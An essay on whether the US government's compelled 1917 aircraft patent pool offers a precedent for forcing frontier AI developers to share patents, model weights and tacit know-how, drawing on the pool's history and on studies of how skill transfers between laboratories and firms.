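# What the compelled aircraft patent pool of 1917 implies for forced sharing of AI know-how

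## What can a state order a company to share?

A patent pool is an agreement by which several patent owners license their patents to one another, and often to outsiders, as a package. In 1917 the United States government pressed the country's aircraft makers into one so that each member could build with inventions the others had patented. The episode is a possible precedent for AI. Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that build the most capable general AI models. A government may one day want to spread what they have to others, and its reason might be defence, competition, or getting every developer to use the best safety methods available.

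The aircraft pool is a difficult precedent for AI because it dealt in patents, while a frontier developer's advantage lies mostly in secret files, unpublished methods and its employees. The law treats these very differently from patents, so how far the 1917 pool can guide AI policy depends on what an order to share can actually make a company hand over.

### Patents, licences and pools

A patent gives an inventor the right, for a limited time, to stop other people from making, using, selling or importing an invention. In the United States the term is generally 20 years from the date of application. According to the USPTO, the US patent office, a patent gives its owner only the right to exclude others, not the right to make the invention. This matters when patents overlap. If one firm has patented a machine and a rival has patented an improvement to it, neither can make the improved machine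 without the other's consent. Patents that a manufacturer needs together to make one product are called complementary. Patents on alternative ways of doing the same job are called substitutes, and they compete with one another.

In return for a patent, the inventor has to publish. The U.S. Code's *§ 112. Specification* requires a description of the invention, and of how to make and use it, "in such full, clear, concise, and exact terms" that a person skilled in the field could do so. The inventor must also describe the best way they know of carrying it out. Neighbouring sections require drawings where they are needed to understand the invention, and let the patent office ask for a model or specimen. This is a demanding standard, but it has two gaps. The description is written for someone who already has the skills of the trade, so it can leave those skills out. It also covers only what the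 inventor knew when applying, so what a factory learns over the following years of production goes unpublished unless somebody files again.

A patent lets its owner forbid others from using an invention, and a licence is the owner's permission to use it. Two owners who license their patents to each other have a cross-licence. A compulsory licence is permission that the state grants without the owner's consent, usually for payment. US law already includes a version of this. USPTO notes that the federal government may use any patented invention without asking, though it owes the owner compensation. None of these arrangements transfers files, tools or people. They only give the licensee permission to use an invention described in a patent it could already read.

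Pools do the same thing on a larger scale. A textbook chapter, *Intellectual Property Pools and Aggregation*, dates the first documented American pool to 1856, when three leading sewing machine makers formed one. In most modern pools, members license their patents to an administrator, who offers the whole bundle to anyone on standard terms and divides the income by a formula. Suppose three owners contribute 15, 35 and 50 patents, and two manufacturers each pay $100 for a licence to all 100. If each patent earns an equal share, the owners receive $30, $70 and $100. A pool makes bargaining easier. Without one, a newcomer who needs patents from twelve firms to make an electric motor has to strike twelve deals, and a single refusal can stop production.

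A patent pool is enough for a firm that already knows how to make the product and lacks only the permissions. Other firms also need know-how. KEI's *Survey of Patent Pools Demonstrates Variety of Purposes and Management Structures* quotes a 2001 patent office paper that described a pool as a way to gather "all the necessary tools to practice a certain technology in one place", which is too broad a claim for those firms. Owners can also manage know-how and data collectively, as KEI's survey points out, but they have to write that into their agreement because it does not come with the patents. Firms with valuable secrets may also prefer to stay out. Biotechnology has produced few pools and none of commercial significance, and the textbook chapter lists worry about exposing commercial secrets as one of several possible reasons.

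### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) covers almost any business or technical information, including formulas, designs, prototypes, processes and computer code. The holder does not publish the information, and the protection has no fixed term.

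The drawback of trade secrecy is that it gives weaker protection than a patent. The statute forbids theft, bribery, espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy, but it expressly allows independent discovery and reverse engineering (taking a product apart to see how it works). The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Antitrust Guidelines for the Licensing of Intellectual Property* (2016 draft revision) note that a patent owner, unlike the holder of a trade secret, can stop even a rival who later arrives at the same invention alone.

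Much of what an AI company knows could qualify as a trade secret. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) lists algorithms, model weights, architecture, training data, research ideas and knowledge of what does not work. Even the fact that a developer is pursuing a particular capability might count. Companies have reason to claim trade secrets broadly, because often nobody settles whether a piece of information qualifies until the parties argue it in court.

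A company can use a patented invention as soon as it has permission, because anyone can read the patent, but permission to use a secret is worth nothing to a company that doesn't know it. To force the sharing of secret know-how, a state therefore has to make the holder disclose it, and disclosure is much harder to undo than a licence. A patent owner still has the patent after the state licenses it to a competitor, whereas the owner of a secret loses it once it becomes public. A government can reduce this risk by binding the recipients to confidentiality, though their engineers will still remember what they have read.

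### Codified and tacit knowledge

Know-how is the practical knowledge needed to make a technology work. Some of it is codified, which means it is written down or stored in a form that others can copy, such as drawings, code and data. The rest is tacit, which means it is skill and judgement that people have not written down or cannot fully write down.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, the economists Ide and Talamàs (2025) distinguish written from tacit knowledge mainly by how easily each transfers. Rules and procedures in a manual move easily from one organisation to another. Tacit knowledge, which people build up by repeatedly seeing what succeeds and what fails, spreads mostly through direct experience and stays with the individuals who have it. Ide and Talamàs quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi's phrase that people "know more than they can tell". They assume this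 distinction as the starting point of a theoretical model and do not measure it.

American law draws its line in a similar place. *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, allows that facts an employee has memorised at work may be trade secrets, but excludes the "personal skills, talents, or abilities" the employee develops there. The employer has no document containing those skills to surrender, and loses them when the employee leaves. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes the same observation about AI researchers, whose contracts may stop them from disclosing specific information but not from taking their general expertise to another job.

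Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, which make up a working model when combined with the code to run them. Ide and Talamàs argue that training puts something like tacit knowledge into those numbers, in a form that machines can use but people cannot read. In 1917 an experienced pilot's or mechanic's skill stayed with that person, whereas a copy of a weights file carries everything the model has learned. But the file does not contain the developer's own tacit knowledge of how to produce such a model. These two kinds of knowledge are easy to confuse, and confusing them leads to mistaken arguments about forced sharing.

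### What a frontier developer holds

A developer's holdings fall into five layers, according to what would change hands.

| Layer | What a recipient would physically receive |
|---|---|
| Patents | A document granting permission, since the text of the patent is already public. |
| Model weights | One or more very large files of numbers. |
| Code and data | Copies of software, and storage full of text, images and other training material. |
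| Training recipes and experiment records | Settings files, internal reports and logs, including those of runs that failed. |
| Staff judgement | No object at all, only the time of people who can explain, demonstrate or do the work. |

A training recipe is the data mixture, settings, schedules and procedures a developer uses to produce a model. It is separate from the weights, which are the product of training. The experiment records matter because they show what the developer tried and dropped. Without them, a recipient may have to pay to repeat the same failed experiments.

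The table omits computing hardware because it is not knowledge, but a recipient still needs it. The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission say in their draft that intellectual property is usually one component among several, and that its value comes from being combined with facilities, a workforce and other intellectual property. For a frontier model, the facilities are data centres.

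Of the five, weights are the easiest to picture as the target of an order. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a defence against the theft of models in use, describes them as months of engineering, curated data and millions of dollars of computing in a compact form that a machine can execute. A competitor with a copy could run or adapt the model at "negligible marginal cost". The competitor would avoid the cost of training, but it would still pay for chips and electricity each time it ran the model.

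Regulators have already written rules that treat model weights as a distinct item. In January 2025, a US framework imposed the first export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, those whose developers do not release the weights, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). The government later rescinded the framework, though the statute behind it still stands. The rule restricted sharing rather than requiring it, so it is not a precedent for compulsion, but it suggests that officials can define weights well enough to regulate them.

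### Permission and ability

The Wright brothers' 1906 patent covered a way of keeping an aeroplane balanced from side to side by twisting its wings. A furniture factory that licensed the patent could lawfully build such wings, but for some time at least it would be unable to. It would first have to find out which timber to use, how to joint it, how tightly to brace the wires, and how a badly rigged wing behaves in the air. The patent explains the principle of control, and a licence adds no information on any of these points.

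With AI, a company can have permission to use all of a developer's patents and still be unable to run its model. A competitor with those licences but no copy of the weights could get answers from the model only as a customer. A thief who copied the weights and the code to run them could run the model without any permission, given enough suitable chips. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025.) Neither would have learned how the developer would train its next model.

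### Four instruments

The mildest thing a state can do is grant a compulsory patent licence, which gives others permission to use the invention and nothing more. The owner can no longer refuse, is normally paid, and otherwise carries on as before.

A government can also press many patent owners into a pool, as happened in 1917. All the members can then use each other's patents, and the state doesn't have to pick out patents one by one. Whether the members must share anything else, such as know-how, depends on what they write into the agreement, and a company with a lead to protect has a strong incentive to include as little as possible.

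An order to disclose or teach know-how goes further, and the two demands differ considerably in difficulty. Disclosing means delivering existing material, such as weights, code, data, recipes and records. An inspector can check the delivery against an inventory, at least roughly. Teaching means the company's engineers instruct a competitor's engineers until the competitor can do the work. An inspector can count the hours of instruction but will struggle to tell whether an expert left out a remark that would have saved the competitor a month.

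Direct control is government ownership, seizure or management of a developer. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which sets out research questions for governments, mentions nationalising domestic developers, forming public-private partnerships and starting a new state project. A new project would not give the state control of an existing company, and it would still need to get weights, recipes and people from somewhere. Taking control of an existing developer avoids the need to transfer its knowledge, but only for as long as the staff choose to stay. If the government wanted to spread an ability across the industry, it would still have to order the developer it controlled to share its knowledge with others.

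Definitions alone only partly settle which of these instruments reaches which layer. A patent licence, however broad, does not deliver files, and an inventory of files does not include the judgement of the people who made them. The rest depends on how much of a technology has passed to others through permission alone, whether rivals have ever really taught one another under government direction, and what an American government could lawfully demand. For AI, it depends most on how much of a developer's lead is in files that someone could copy, and how much is in people who would have to cooperate.

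## What did the 1917 aircraft pool compel, and what did it leave with the firms?

The pool grew out of a dispute over what the Wright brothers' wing-twisting patent covered. The patent's claims extended to any system that moved the wing edges on the two sides in opposite directions. Glenn Curtiss balanced his aircraft with hinged flaps called ailerons, which every aeroplane had by 1915. The Wrights sued him in 1909 and won in 1914. His lawyer, W. Benton Crisp, then persuaded him to change the flap controls slightly, and the Wright company had to begin its case again, as Bittlingmayer recounts in *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement* (1988). In 1916 Curtiss obtained a patent on a flying boat with wing flaps and used it to claim royalties on all aeroplanes.

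Orville Wright had sold his company in October 1915. In December 1916 its new owners, by then called Wright-Martin, wrote to other manufacturers demanding a fee of 5% of the price of each aircraft, with a minimum of $10,000 a year. The army and navy were ordering more aircraft and feared that the manufacturers would pass the fees on to them. In January 1917 they asked for help from the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a research body that Congress had set up two years earlier.

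One NACA member proposed asking Congress for a compulsory licence. Three weeks later the committee resolved to recommend that the government buy the basic patents. According to Alex Roland's history of the committee (NASA, 2024), Wright-Martin was willing to sell, but its meeting with the committee also produced the idea of a cross-licence like the one car makers already had.

Before negotiating, the committee went to Congress for leverage. By early March it had a rider on a naval spending bill that provided $1 million and let the government acquire basic aircraft patents "by purchase, condemnation, donation, or otherwise". Condemnation means the state takes private property and compensates the owner. On 22 March the committee proposed that the manufacturers all join an association and pay it $200 for each aircraft they built.

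The United States entered the war in April. According to the Manufacturers Aircraft Association's *The 1919 Aircraft Year Book* (1919), the pool's own account, officials first planned for 3,000 aircraft and then, after British and French missions arrived, for 20,000. At that volume, Wright-Martin's share of the March royalty, $135 an aircraft, would have come to $2.7 million. Talks among the manufacturers broke down. In June the committee insisted on a cap on royalties, and on 24 July 1917 the Manufacturers Aircraft Association was formed to run the pool.

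### A contract signed under threat

Each member paid $1,000 to join and $200 for every aircraft it built. Of that $200, according to Bittlingmayer, $135 went to Wright-Martin, $40 to Curtiss, and $25 to the association for running costs and for purposes such as buying up patents. Payments to either firm would stop once it had collected $2 million or its patent expired, and Curtiss's share would rise to $175 once Wright-Martin's payments ended. Wright-Martin had been demanding $1,000 an aircraft, which some firms had paid, so its share under the pool was less than a seventh of its asking price.

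The pool agreement was formally an ordinary contract. The pressure to sign it came from the government's condemnation power and the orders it was about to place. *The Patent Pool*, a page on a museum website about the Wrights, reports that Wright-Martin and Curtiss agreed in June and immediately received contracts worth millions of dollars. Britain and France had also approached American manufacturers with large orders, so the US government wasn't yet the only possible customer, but it soon nearly was. *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma*, a conference paper on the pool's early years, describes the industry as "wholly reliant on federal contracts".

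"Compelled" fits Wright-Martin fairly well, since the company resisted and Bittlingmayer attributes both the timing of the agreement and its modest royalties to the threat of government action. But if Wright-Martin had refused to sign, it would have faced a forced sale with compensation, which would not have ruined it. In March the NACA suggested that the government might pay Wright-Martin and Curtiss $1 million each, which both had apparently found acceptable, although Congress had set aside only half the total. By 1933 each company had collected its full $2 million from the pool.

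Curtiss was less clearly compelled. The pool released its members from past infringement claims against one another, which ended the Wright case, and Curtiss's own lawyer was the pool's chief architect. Several of the other charter members probably gained, since a fixed fee replaced the risk of a lawsuit and an uncertain royalty. So the government compelled one reluctant owner to accept a low price, while most of the others had reason to want the deal.

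The threat of condemnation continued after July 1917. In the spring of 1918 the members halved the royalty. The association's yearbook presents the cut as a saving the association made for the government's benefit. According to Bittlingmayer, the secretary of the navy suggested the cut and again raised the possibility of condemnation.

The government also had to protect the pool from its own antitrust law. Within weeks of the signing, the Aeronautical Society of America complained to President Wilson that the agreement was an aircraft trust. In October the attorney general ruled that it did not violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute. *Clearing Away All Obstacles*, a newspaper report of the time, described the ruling as removing a possible serious obstacle to a $640 million aircraft programme. Still, Roland found that even the pool's most ardent defenders could not deny that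 it favoured large established companies over small inventors.

### What the members licensed and what they kept

The agreement applied to aircraft structures and comprised 130 patents in 1917. Its text expressly leaves out "the engine and engine accessories".

| What a member had | What the agreement required of it |
|---|---|
| Airframe patents in 1917 | License them to all other members, without royalty except for the payments to Wright-Martin and Curtiss. |
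| Airframe patents acquired later | License these too, with a royalty only if arbitrators judged the invention important enough. |
| Designs of complete aircraft | Accept that the government could have another manufacturer build them, for 1% of the purchase price and at most $50,000 a model. |
| Engines and instruments | Nothing. |
| Production methods, trade secrets, staff | No duty that Bittlingmayer or Roland describes. |

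Under the clause on later patents, a company that invented a better wing in 1920 had already agreed to let its competitors use it. It could earn a royalty if, for example, the invention performed a function new to the field or was "of striking character". Three arbitrators decided whether it qualified, with no appeal to the courts. They were fairly strict. Of the 159 patents that members brought to arbitration between 1929 and 1935, 87 earned nothing and 51 received cash awards. A member could leave, but the patents it had put into the pool stayed there.

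Bittlingmayer explains both this clause and the exclusion of engines by holdouts, where the owner of a necessary patent refuses to license it until the others pay a very high price. If members could have kept new patents out of the pool, each would have had a reason to withhold its own while using everyone else's, and the pool would have collapsed. The risk was lower for engines and instruments. An engine tended to rely on one patent or a cluster from the same inventor, and often came from a supplier that built no aircraft.

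The design clause is the closest the agreement came to sharing know-how. According to the yearbook, the company that held a design would supply "full plans and specifications" to the company that wanted to build it, in return for the fee. Plans contain much more than a patent, since they have to show a factory what to make. But the clause covered finished designs, not the methods the original company used to produce them, and the members later dropped it.

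Roland concludes that members were to share their "ideas and techniques" openly, which is broader than any contract term he or Bittlingmayer lists. Neither mentions a duty to disclose workshop methods, lend engineers or reveal trade secrets. The contract could still have included such a duty, but it would be strange for both to leave out a requirement to train competitors.

### How the factories learned to build aircraft

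To get 20,000 aircraft, the government turned to the car industry. Car makers were nervous about patents because they remembered the long fight over George Selden's claim to have patented the automobile. They also, in the yearbook's words, "were not acquainted with aircraft production methods, inspection or design". The cross-licence dealt with the patent problem but not with their lack of knowledge about aircraft.

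Other companies and government missions helped with the second. Established manufacturers offered designs and sample aircraft to the newcomers, and the association's members were asked to help prepare car factories for the work. The yearbook is a trade association's praise of itself, and it does not record how many engineers went or how long they stayed. The industry did learn. Quarterly output under the agreement rose from 462 aircraft to 4,194 between mid-1917 and the end of 1918, and the association's president said the workforce grew from 5,500 to 175,000. Some of that growth may have needed the licence, but the roughly 170,000 new workers can't have learned their jobs from it.

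The government also gathered technical information itself. Joseph Ames, a physicist on the NACA, led a scientific mission to Europe in the spring of 1917 to exchange technical information with the Allies, and another member, William Durand, later went to Paris to send back what he could learn from the front. Delivering information did not guarantee that anyone would use it. Ames wrote that he reported to the production authorities within three days of his return and that "no one believed me", which he blamed on officials' attachment to American-made things.

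The Liberty engine, which American firms developed for wartime aircraft, had even less to do with the pool, which never covered it. In June 1916, a year before the pool existed, the NACA brought engine manufacturers and military buyers together. They spent the morning blaming one another, but after lunch they agreed to work out specifications and production together in a committee. The manufacturers exchanged knowledge at this meeting, and Roland credits the engine to the cooperation that began there.

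Mowery (2015), in *Breakthrough innovations in aircraft and the intellectual property system, 1900-1975*, suggests why a patent licence transfers so little know-how. He studied later commercial aircraft, where much of the progress came from small improvements made after a design had entered service. The knowledge behind those improvements is "rarely patented or patentable" and is often embedded in an organisation. If the same was true of wartime factories, even a pool of every aircraft patent in the country would have left most of that knowledge with the firms.

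### Was there a deadlock to break?

In the standard account, the pool rescued an industry that patents had halted. Roland writes that lawsuits and threats of suits had frightened many manufacturers out of the field, that royalties were making aircraft prohibitively expensive, and that Wright-Martin's letter was the last straw. Archives West's guide to the pool's surviving papers, *Manufacturers Aircraft Association records, 1843-1979*, likewise says that litigation had "seriously retarded" American aeronautical development.

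Katznelson and Howells (2015), in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*, argue that manufacturers faced no patent barrier and that officials invented one to persuade Congress to authorise condemnation. On their reading, the government, which was the dominant buyer of aircraft, used the threat of condemnation to push royalties down. They call the result "a nearly costless technology transfer" that the government imposed on its suppliers. The transfer was mostly permission to use patents at low royalties, rather than know-how.

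The best evidence in *How the US government invented and exploited the “patent troll” hold-up myth* (Oxford University Press, 2014), which summarizes the researchers' case, concerns Curtiss. The Wright company won in court but never obtained an order to stop him manufacturing. He built the country's leading aviation business, and by October 1916 he reportedly had $11 million in orders. The researchers' figures, as reported on the museum page *Patent Wars Sidebar*, show that American aircraft production, patenting and investment were all rising before 1917. They put Wright-Martin's royalty under the pool at about 1%, while Congress, in a 1917 statute, treated 5% as fair for a single enemy-owned patent.

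The industry's slow start has other possible explanations. The US Army ordered only 59 aeroplanes in the eight years before 1916, and few companies would build a factory for that. When it ordered 366 in 1916, it received 64. Charles Walcott, who headed the NACA's executive committee, took such figures as signs of a deadlock, but we would also expect them from inexperienced factories with a sudden rush of orders. *The Anti-Commons Revisited* (Barnett, 2016) concludes that patent litigation did not discourage aircraft production and attributes the slow start to non-legal factors.

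The revisionists probably go too far when they say there was no problem. Wright-Martin made its general demand only in December 1916, so growth before that date is weak evidence of what the demand would have done. Bittlingmayer reports that some firms were reluctant to take government contracts because they feared infringement suits, and the yearbook says the same of the car makers, though it was hardly a neutral source. *Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers’ Patent* (2015), a post on the blog Patent Progress, defends the older account and disputes one of Katznelson and Howells's main contentions. The evidence best fits a real legal risk, mostly for newcomers, that officials exaggerated into a national stoppage.

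Whether the low royalty was unfair is a separate question. Bittlingmayer offers a defence of the government's condemnation of patents for war planes, which is that it stops owners from collecting a wartime premium. An inventor bargaining in peacetime would have accepted far less than a government will pay when it is desperate for aircraft. Katznelson and Howells would answer that a buyer this powerful can also push the price below what any fair bargain would have set. Both arguments assume that the threat of condemnation lowered the royalty.

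### What each account implies for AI

On the standard account, several companies held complementary patents, each could block the others, and the government pushed them into a settlement they had failed to negotiate privately. If that account is right, the 1917 pool is a precedent for removing a legal obstruction. Anyone who cites it in favour of an AI pool then has to show that frontier developers' patents are what stops others from building comparable models. If the obstacle is secrecy, skill or the cost of computing, a pool like the 1917 one wouldn't remove it.

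Katznelson and Howells read the precedent as one about bargaining power, a reading that may be more useful to a government that wants to force sharing. A dominant customer could make disclosure a condition of its contracts and need not limit itself to patents. But that power depended on circumstances that may not hold for AI. Aircraft makers came to depend on government orders, while an AI developer with large commercial sales could more easily refuse. The government could also have carried out its 1917 threat to condemn the Wright patent without the owner's help. It could then have let any factory use the invention without any explanation from Wright-Martin's engineers. Whatever today's law lets a government take, seizing property does not by itself make researchers teach what they know.

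They also report that patenting declined after 1917 and that aircraft sales barely grew for a decade. They suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, that cheap compulsory access may have weakened the incentive to invent. The collapse of military demand after the war is an obvious alternative explanation for the weak sales.

Whichever account is right, the design clause is the term with the closest equivalent in AI. A modern version would let the government give one developer's weights or training recipes to another contractor for a set fee. The 1917 clause shows that companies will agree to such a term under enough pressure. It is much weaker evidence that the term works, because Bittlingmayer does not report how often the government used it or whether a company that received another's plans could build the aircraft without further help.

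## Why does a licence or a blueprint not carry the skill to use it?

Under the design clause of 1917, a company could receive another company's full plans for an aircraft. Whether its factory could build from them depended on how much of the other company's skill was written down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi's *Tacit Knowing* (1962) gives the classic explanation of why some skill never is. A cyclist keeps his balance without knowing how, and may even hold a completely wrong theory about it. He attends to the ride as a whole and relies on many small muscular adjustments that he doesn't notice one by one. If he gave them his full attention, he would lose the ability to ride.

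Polanyi thought we recognise things in the same way. Medical students read lists of symptoms, but they learn to diagnose by examining patients. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, hesitated when investigators showed him photographs of his suspected accomplice, and recognised the man only after seeing a film of him walking.

People do teach one another to ride bicycles, but Polanyi argued that the instructions work only because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to follow them, and that a pupil who succeeds has found out something the teacher couldn't say. He conceded that studies of movement can identify some of the elements of a skill, so the unsaid part can shrink. He also held that all knowledge ultimately rests on tacit understanding, but the argument about blueprints depends only on the much narrower claim that instructions leave a gap the recipient has to close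 by trying.

### Three reasons knowledge stays unwritten

Tacit knowledge includes both what people have not written down and what they cannot write down. The difference matters a great deal to a government drafting a disclosure order.

Some knowledge stays unwritten because nobody can put it into words, such as how to balance on a bicycle. A disclosure order can't transfer this knowledge, because the holder has nothing to hand over. At most, the holder can demonstrate the skill while someone else practises it.

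Other knowledge stays unwritten because nobody has paid to have it written down. A foreman may be able to explain why he rejects certain pieces of timber, but his workers already know, so he has had no reason to put it in a manual. A government can order him to write one if somebody pays for the work and waits for it to be finished.

Other knowledge is missing from a licence or blueprint because its holder conceals it. An order backed by penalties suits this case well, but the inspector has to understand the technology well enough to notice what has been left out.

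Real cases do not always fit one of the three. Harry Collins, a sociologist, sorted what scientists learn from visiting one another into five kinds in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001). One kind is what experts deliberately conceal, together with details that journals have no room for. At the other extreme is ability like that of native speakers, who speak their language correctly without knowing how. The other three kinds lie between these. An expert may follow a habit without realising it matters. Expert and learner may be concentrating on different variables, so the expert doesn't think to mention something and the learner doesn't think to ask. And some things are easy to show but very hard to describe.

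An expert who doesn't know that a habit matters will leave it out of even an honest disclosure. An order to disclose won't produce this unwritten knowledge unless somebody first recognises its importance.

### Laboratories copying a laser

Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser, known as the TEA laser, that worked at atmospheric pressure, when nobody else had got beyond about half that pressure. It was small and fairly cheap. The equipment cost perhaps £500 to £2,000, and somebody who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. It was also a good test of whether knowledge had passed from one laboratory to another, because a copy either worked or it didn't.

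For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed staff at seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser in the summer of 1971, and later at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had come. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished papers and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all learned from people who had built a working one, through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff. Two attempts failed, and in both the teachers "had all the particulars" but had never built a working laser.

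The teachers often didn't know what made their own lasers work. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which one laboratory found impossibly difficult. Another British group filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that collaboration on this point could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

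He gave another example in a *Physics Today* Q&A. The laser's circuit diagram correctly showed what to connect, but not the length of the wire between the capacitor and the top electrode. A physicist working only from the diagram would naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench, which would make the wire too long. Its inductance (its resistance to a rapid change in current) would then stop the laser working. Anybody who had visited a working laboratory would have built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

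Concealment also played a part. Nobody refused a visit, but some laboratories showed only part of their apparatus, and some scientists answered questions but volunteered nothing. One told Collins that he had always told the truth "but not the whole truth". A member of the laboratory that invented the laser said that a published article contains enough to prove that its authors did the work, but never enough for others to repeat it. The most helpful British laboratory was also the furthest ahead, and had little to fear from the rest.

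Physicists couldn't build the laser from the articles partly because the authors had held things back, so Collins's study is weaker evidence about knowledge that nobody can articulate than people sometimes suppose. Collins also warned that the field was new and not typical of science, and he allowed that a laboratory might reinvent the device without any help. A later article gave scale drawings, instructions for making a special tool and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory that set out to follow it still telephoned the authors first, and after the call decided to make the electrodes from a different material.

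The study does establish that competent specialists who had the relevant papers, and in some cases internal reports, could fail to make a fairly simple device. The inventors' commercial arrangements fit this finding, since two Canadian firms that bought patent rights also received engineers' drawings and continuing consultancy.

### Measuring sapphire

The sapphire case is better evidence on what people can't put into words, because the teacher was trying to help. For about 20 years, physicists at Moscow State University had reported that vibrations in sapphire crystals die away extraordinarily slowly. They claimed that the quality factor, or Q, which is higher the longer a crystal rings, reached up to 400 million at room temperature. Until the summer of 1999, nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 50 million.

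A group from Glasgow University spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian physicist then worked in Glasgow for a week, but neither visit produced a high reading. He returned the following summer, and after about 90 hours in the laboratory over eight days, he and the group measured a value of more than 100 million.

Many of the lessons were about hanging the crystal so that its energy didn't leak away. The Glasgow group had used steel piano wire, while the Russian used fine silk thread on a very short suspension, with a trace of grease where the thread met the crystal. He sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The experimenters judged the right amount of grease by eye. He also pumped his vacuum chamber down for only half as long as the Glasgow group had, which saved time for more attempts. He kept making tiny adjustments for days after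 the Glasgow physicists would have accepted the result and stopped.

Collins notes that a book by the Moscow group had already mentioned pork fat at the point of contact and included a drawing with a short suspension, though readers could easily have taken the drawing as schematic. Readers therefore had at least two of the important facts but did not know how much they mattered. The case suggests that even a willing expert and a skilled recipient may need weeks of shared work. It also shows that the need for a teacher can end, since a member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

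### Nuclear weapons designers

Weapons design is a much larger undertaking than either experiment. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) concluded from the history of how nuclear weapons developed and spread, and from designers' recollections, that tacit knowledge is crucial to the work. They argued that if design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in an important but qualified sense have been uninvented. A state that wanted them again would have to come closer to reinventing them than to copying them.

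According to the researchers' own summary in The Independent, the physicists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, badly misjudged the task. They expected the difficulty to lie in producing plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems that nobody had expected to be hard.

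This is good evidence that knowing the physics leaves most of the engineering still to do, but weaker evidence that a newcomer needs a teacher. Designers' recollections are an awkward source on the second point, because people whose jobs depend on a skill have reason to call it irreplaceable. The Soviet Union had excellent physicists but no American instructors when it tested its first bomb in August 1949, using a design that Fuchs had passed on from Los Alamos. Much of the time between receiving the design and testing the bomb went into producing plutonium. The word "qualified" in MacKenzie and Spinardi's conclusion is therefore important, because losing the designers would make a bomb slower and more expensive to build but would not stop a capable state from building one.

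### What a transfer costs

Economists can measure this difficulty as a cost. Teece (1977), in *Technology transfer by multinational firms*, measured the value of the resources companies used to get a manufacturing technology working in a plant abroad. His study is usually quoted as covering 26 projects, in which transfer costs averaged 19% of total project cost and ranged from 2% to 59%.

Suppose a company spends $500 million on a new plant abroad. At Teece's average, $95 million of that would pay for transferring the technology, and the rest would pay for everything else, such as buildings and machinery. The transfer would cost $10 million at the bottom of his range and $295 million at the top, so the average is a poor guide to any particular project.

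In *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, a companion study of twenty international projects, Teece (1977) found that companies could finish a transfer sooner by spending more. Saving time cost more when nobody had yet used the technology commercially. A government trying to spread a new technology quickly would therefore face these higher costs.

Teece's work shows that transferring know-how takes real resources even after the parties have settled who may use the patents. It doesn't show what an unwilling transfer would cost, because the multinational firms he studied chose their projects and wanted the new plants to run. A company ordered to equip a competitor would probably need more money and supervision to reach the same result.

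### Paying someone to teach

If know-how is expensive to pass on and hard to inspect, it is a little surprising that companies can sell it at all. The buyer can't judge the teaching before it happens, and the seller can't take it back afterwards. Both sides face what economists call moral hazard, where one party can do less than it promised because the other can't check. Mendi (2007), who studied technology contracts signed by Spanish firms, notes that the problem is milder for written, legally protected technology, since the parties can describe what they are trading.

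Ashish Arora's *Licensing Tacit Knowledge* (1995) explains how a simple contract can overcome this problem by selling the patent licence and the know-how together. The explanation assumes that each is worth more with the other. The numbers in the following example are invented.

| What the buyer ends up with | Value to the buyer |
|---|---|
| Licence and know-how | $10 million |
| Licence only | $4 million |
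| Know-how only, used in a version that avoids the patent | $3 million |
| Neither | $0 |

Suppose teaching costs the seller $1 million. Under the contract, the buyer pays $3 million on signing and another $5 million after the teaching, and loses the licence if it doesn't make the second payment. If the seller has taught properly, what the buyer has is worth $10 million with the licence and $3 million without it. Refusing to pay would lose the buyer $7 million to save $5 million, so it pays. If the seller has taught nothing, the licence is worth only $4 million to the buyer, which would give it up rather than pay $5 million. The seller therefore spends the $1 million on teaching because it can't collect the second payment otherwise, and no one has to inspect the lessons.

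A compulsory licence removes the threat that makes this contract work, because the buyer keeps its permission even if it doesn't pay for the teaching. A court could order the buyer to pay, but then the seller would be paid even for bad teaching, unless the court could prove it was bad. The state would have to find another way to give the seller a reason to teach well.

Other contracts tie know-how to something easier to enforce. *Contracting for tacit knowledge* uses Indian data to suggest that requiring the buyer to purchase certain inputs from the seller can make these deals more efficient. Dechenaux, Thursby and Thursby studied companies that license university inventions and often hire the inventor as a paid consultant. Their model and a survey of 112 businesses support combining consultancy with milestones, agreed stages that the licensee has to reach. The parties can check whether a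 milestone has been met, but they usually can't check the quality of a professor's advice.

Apprenticeship has long had the same underlying problem. Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, builds a model in which no outsider can verify tacit knowledge, so any contract to teach it is incomplete. Earlier research he cites is about masters who skimp on training once they have taken on an apprentice.

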